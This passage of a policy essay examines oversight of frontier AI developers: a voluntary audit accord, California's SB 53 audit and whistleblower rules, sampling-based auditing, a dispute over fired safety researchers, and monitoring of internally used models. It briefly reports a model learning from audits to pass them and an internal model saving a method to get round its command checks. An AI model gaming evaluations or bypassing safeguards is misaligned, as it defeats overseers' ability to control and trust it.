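4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

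The accord applies to the company and covers faults from discovery to repair, which suits a system that changes every week. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

In early December the companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

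According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of the state's SB 53 would have required outside audits every year, starting in 2030 so that the new industry of AI auditors had time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties.

An auditor who depends on the company for information can be misled even if nobody lies. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel uses the term "information capture" for the equivalent problem for regulators, where a company may share only selected evidence, or so much complex material that nobody can evaluate it. METR faced a similar problem when it reviewed Mythos 5.2 with limited information from Anthropic.

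One partial remedy is to let the auditor choose the cases. Suppose a developer has marked 1,000 faults as corrected, but a tenth of the corrections don't work. An auditor who picks 30 at random and repeats the original tests has about a 96% chance of finding at least one that failed. The auditor could then ask for the rejected versions and the release decision for that correction. This works only if the developer's list of faults is complete, so the auditor should also search some raw logs for faults missing from the list.

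Auditors have to re-examine a system that keeps learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that they would need continuing access to the system's weights, training data and updates. It also warns that a model tested while it is learning may learn from the tests and get better at passing them. The developer should therefore keep audit sessions out of the training data, and the auditor should check that the developer does this.

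### Warnings from inside

Employees usually learn about a fault before any auditor does. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law. They can report their concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also accept anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share the reports with directors each quarter. Directors can then learn of a concern even if a manager would prefer to release on time. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have protected contractors too.

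On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

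These accounts are partly compatible. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information, and an employee can break it while trying to give an evaluator what they need. Judging who was right would require seeing the messages and the policy, and knowing how OpenAI treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

The effect of the dismissals on colleagues doesn't depend on who was right. Suppose ten employees notice a fault and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 89%. If the dismissals made them more cautious, so that each had only a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would fall to 40%. These figures are invented, but a developer that relies on its staff to notice what its tests miss should want to know the real ones, for example from an anonymous survey.

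The case also exposes a gap in SB 53, because private evaluators such as METR aren't on its list of who can receive protected disclosures. A developer could close the gap by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation begins, what its researchers may tell the evaluator and who will settle disputes. If the evaluator also had a copy, it would know when someone had told a researcher to withhold something.

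### Models that only the developer uses

A developer may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Customers can't complain about an unreleased model, and independent researchers can't test it unless the company invites them. The model can still do harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, a case where the danger depends partly on the company's other systems and staff.

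Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a weekly update to an internal model never requires a public report. The developer instead sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. On a three-month schedule, a developer could go through thirteen weekly versions between summaries. Lawmakers considered making the assessments public but decided against it. Secrecy can be justified when an assessment describes a weakness that an attacker could use, but it leaves the state's emergency office to find any mistakes in the developer's reasoning without the public's help.

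Internal models deserve at least as much scrutiny as public ones, because they may help build the next generation. While Anthropic's staff were using a near-final version of Fable 5.1, it saved a method for getting round its command checks. Anthropic's monitoring caught that case, but outsiders cannot know how many others it missed.

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Suppose staff use the model for other work during those two weeks and monitor 1,000 sessions a day. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would then have about a 75% chance of appearing before the model starts to influence its successors. That is a real benefit for a short delay, provided somebody recognises the fault. The wait would do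 little about faults that emerge only in capabilities research or take months to notice.

Amodei described the wait as an experiment, so Anthropic can end it. Competitors that don't wait gain two weeks of research with every model. Both facts make it important to know whether the wait achieves anything. Anthropic could give its outside auditor a list of the faults staff found during each 14-day wait, with the date of each discovery and any change to the model that followed.
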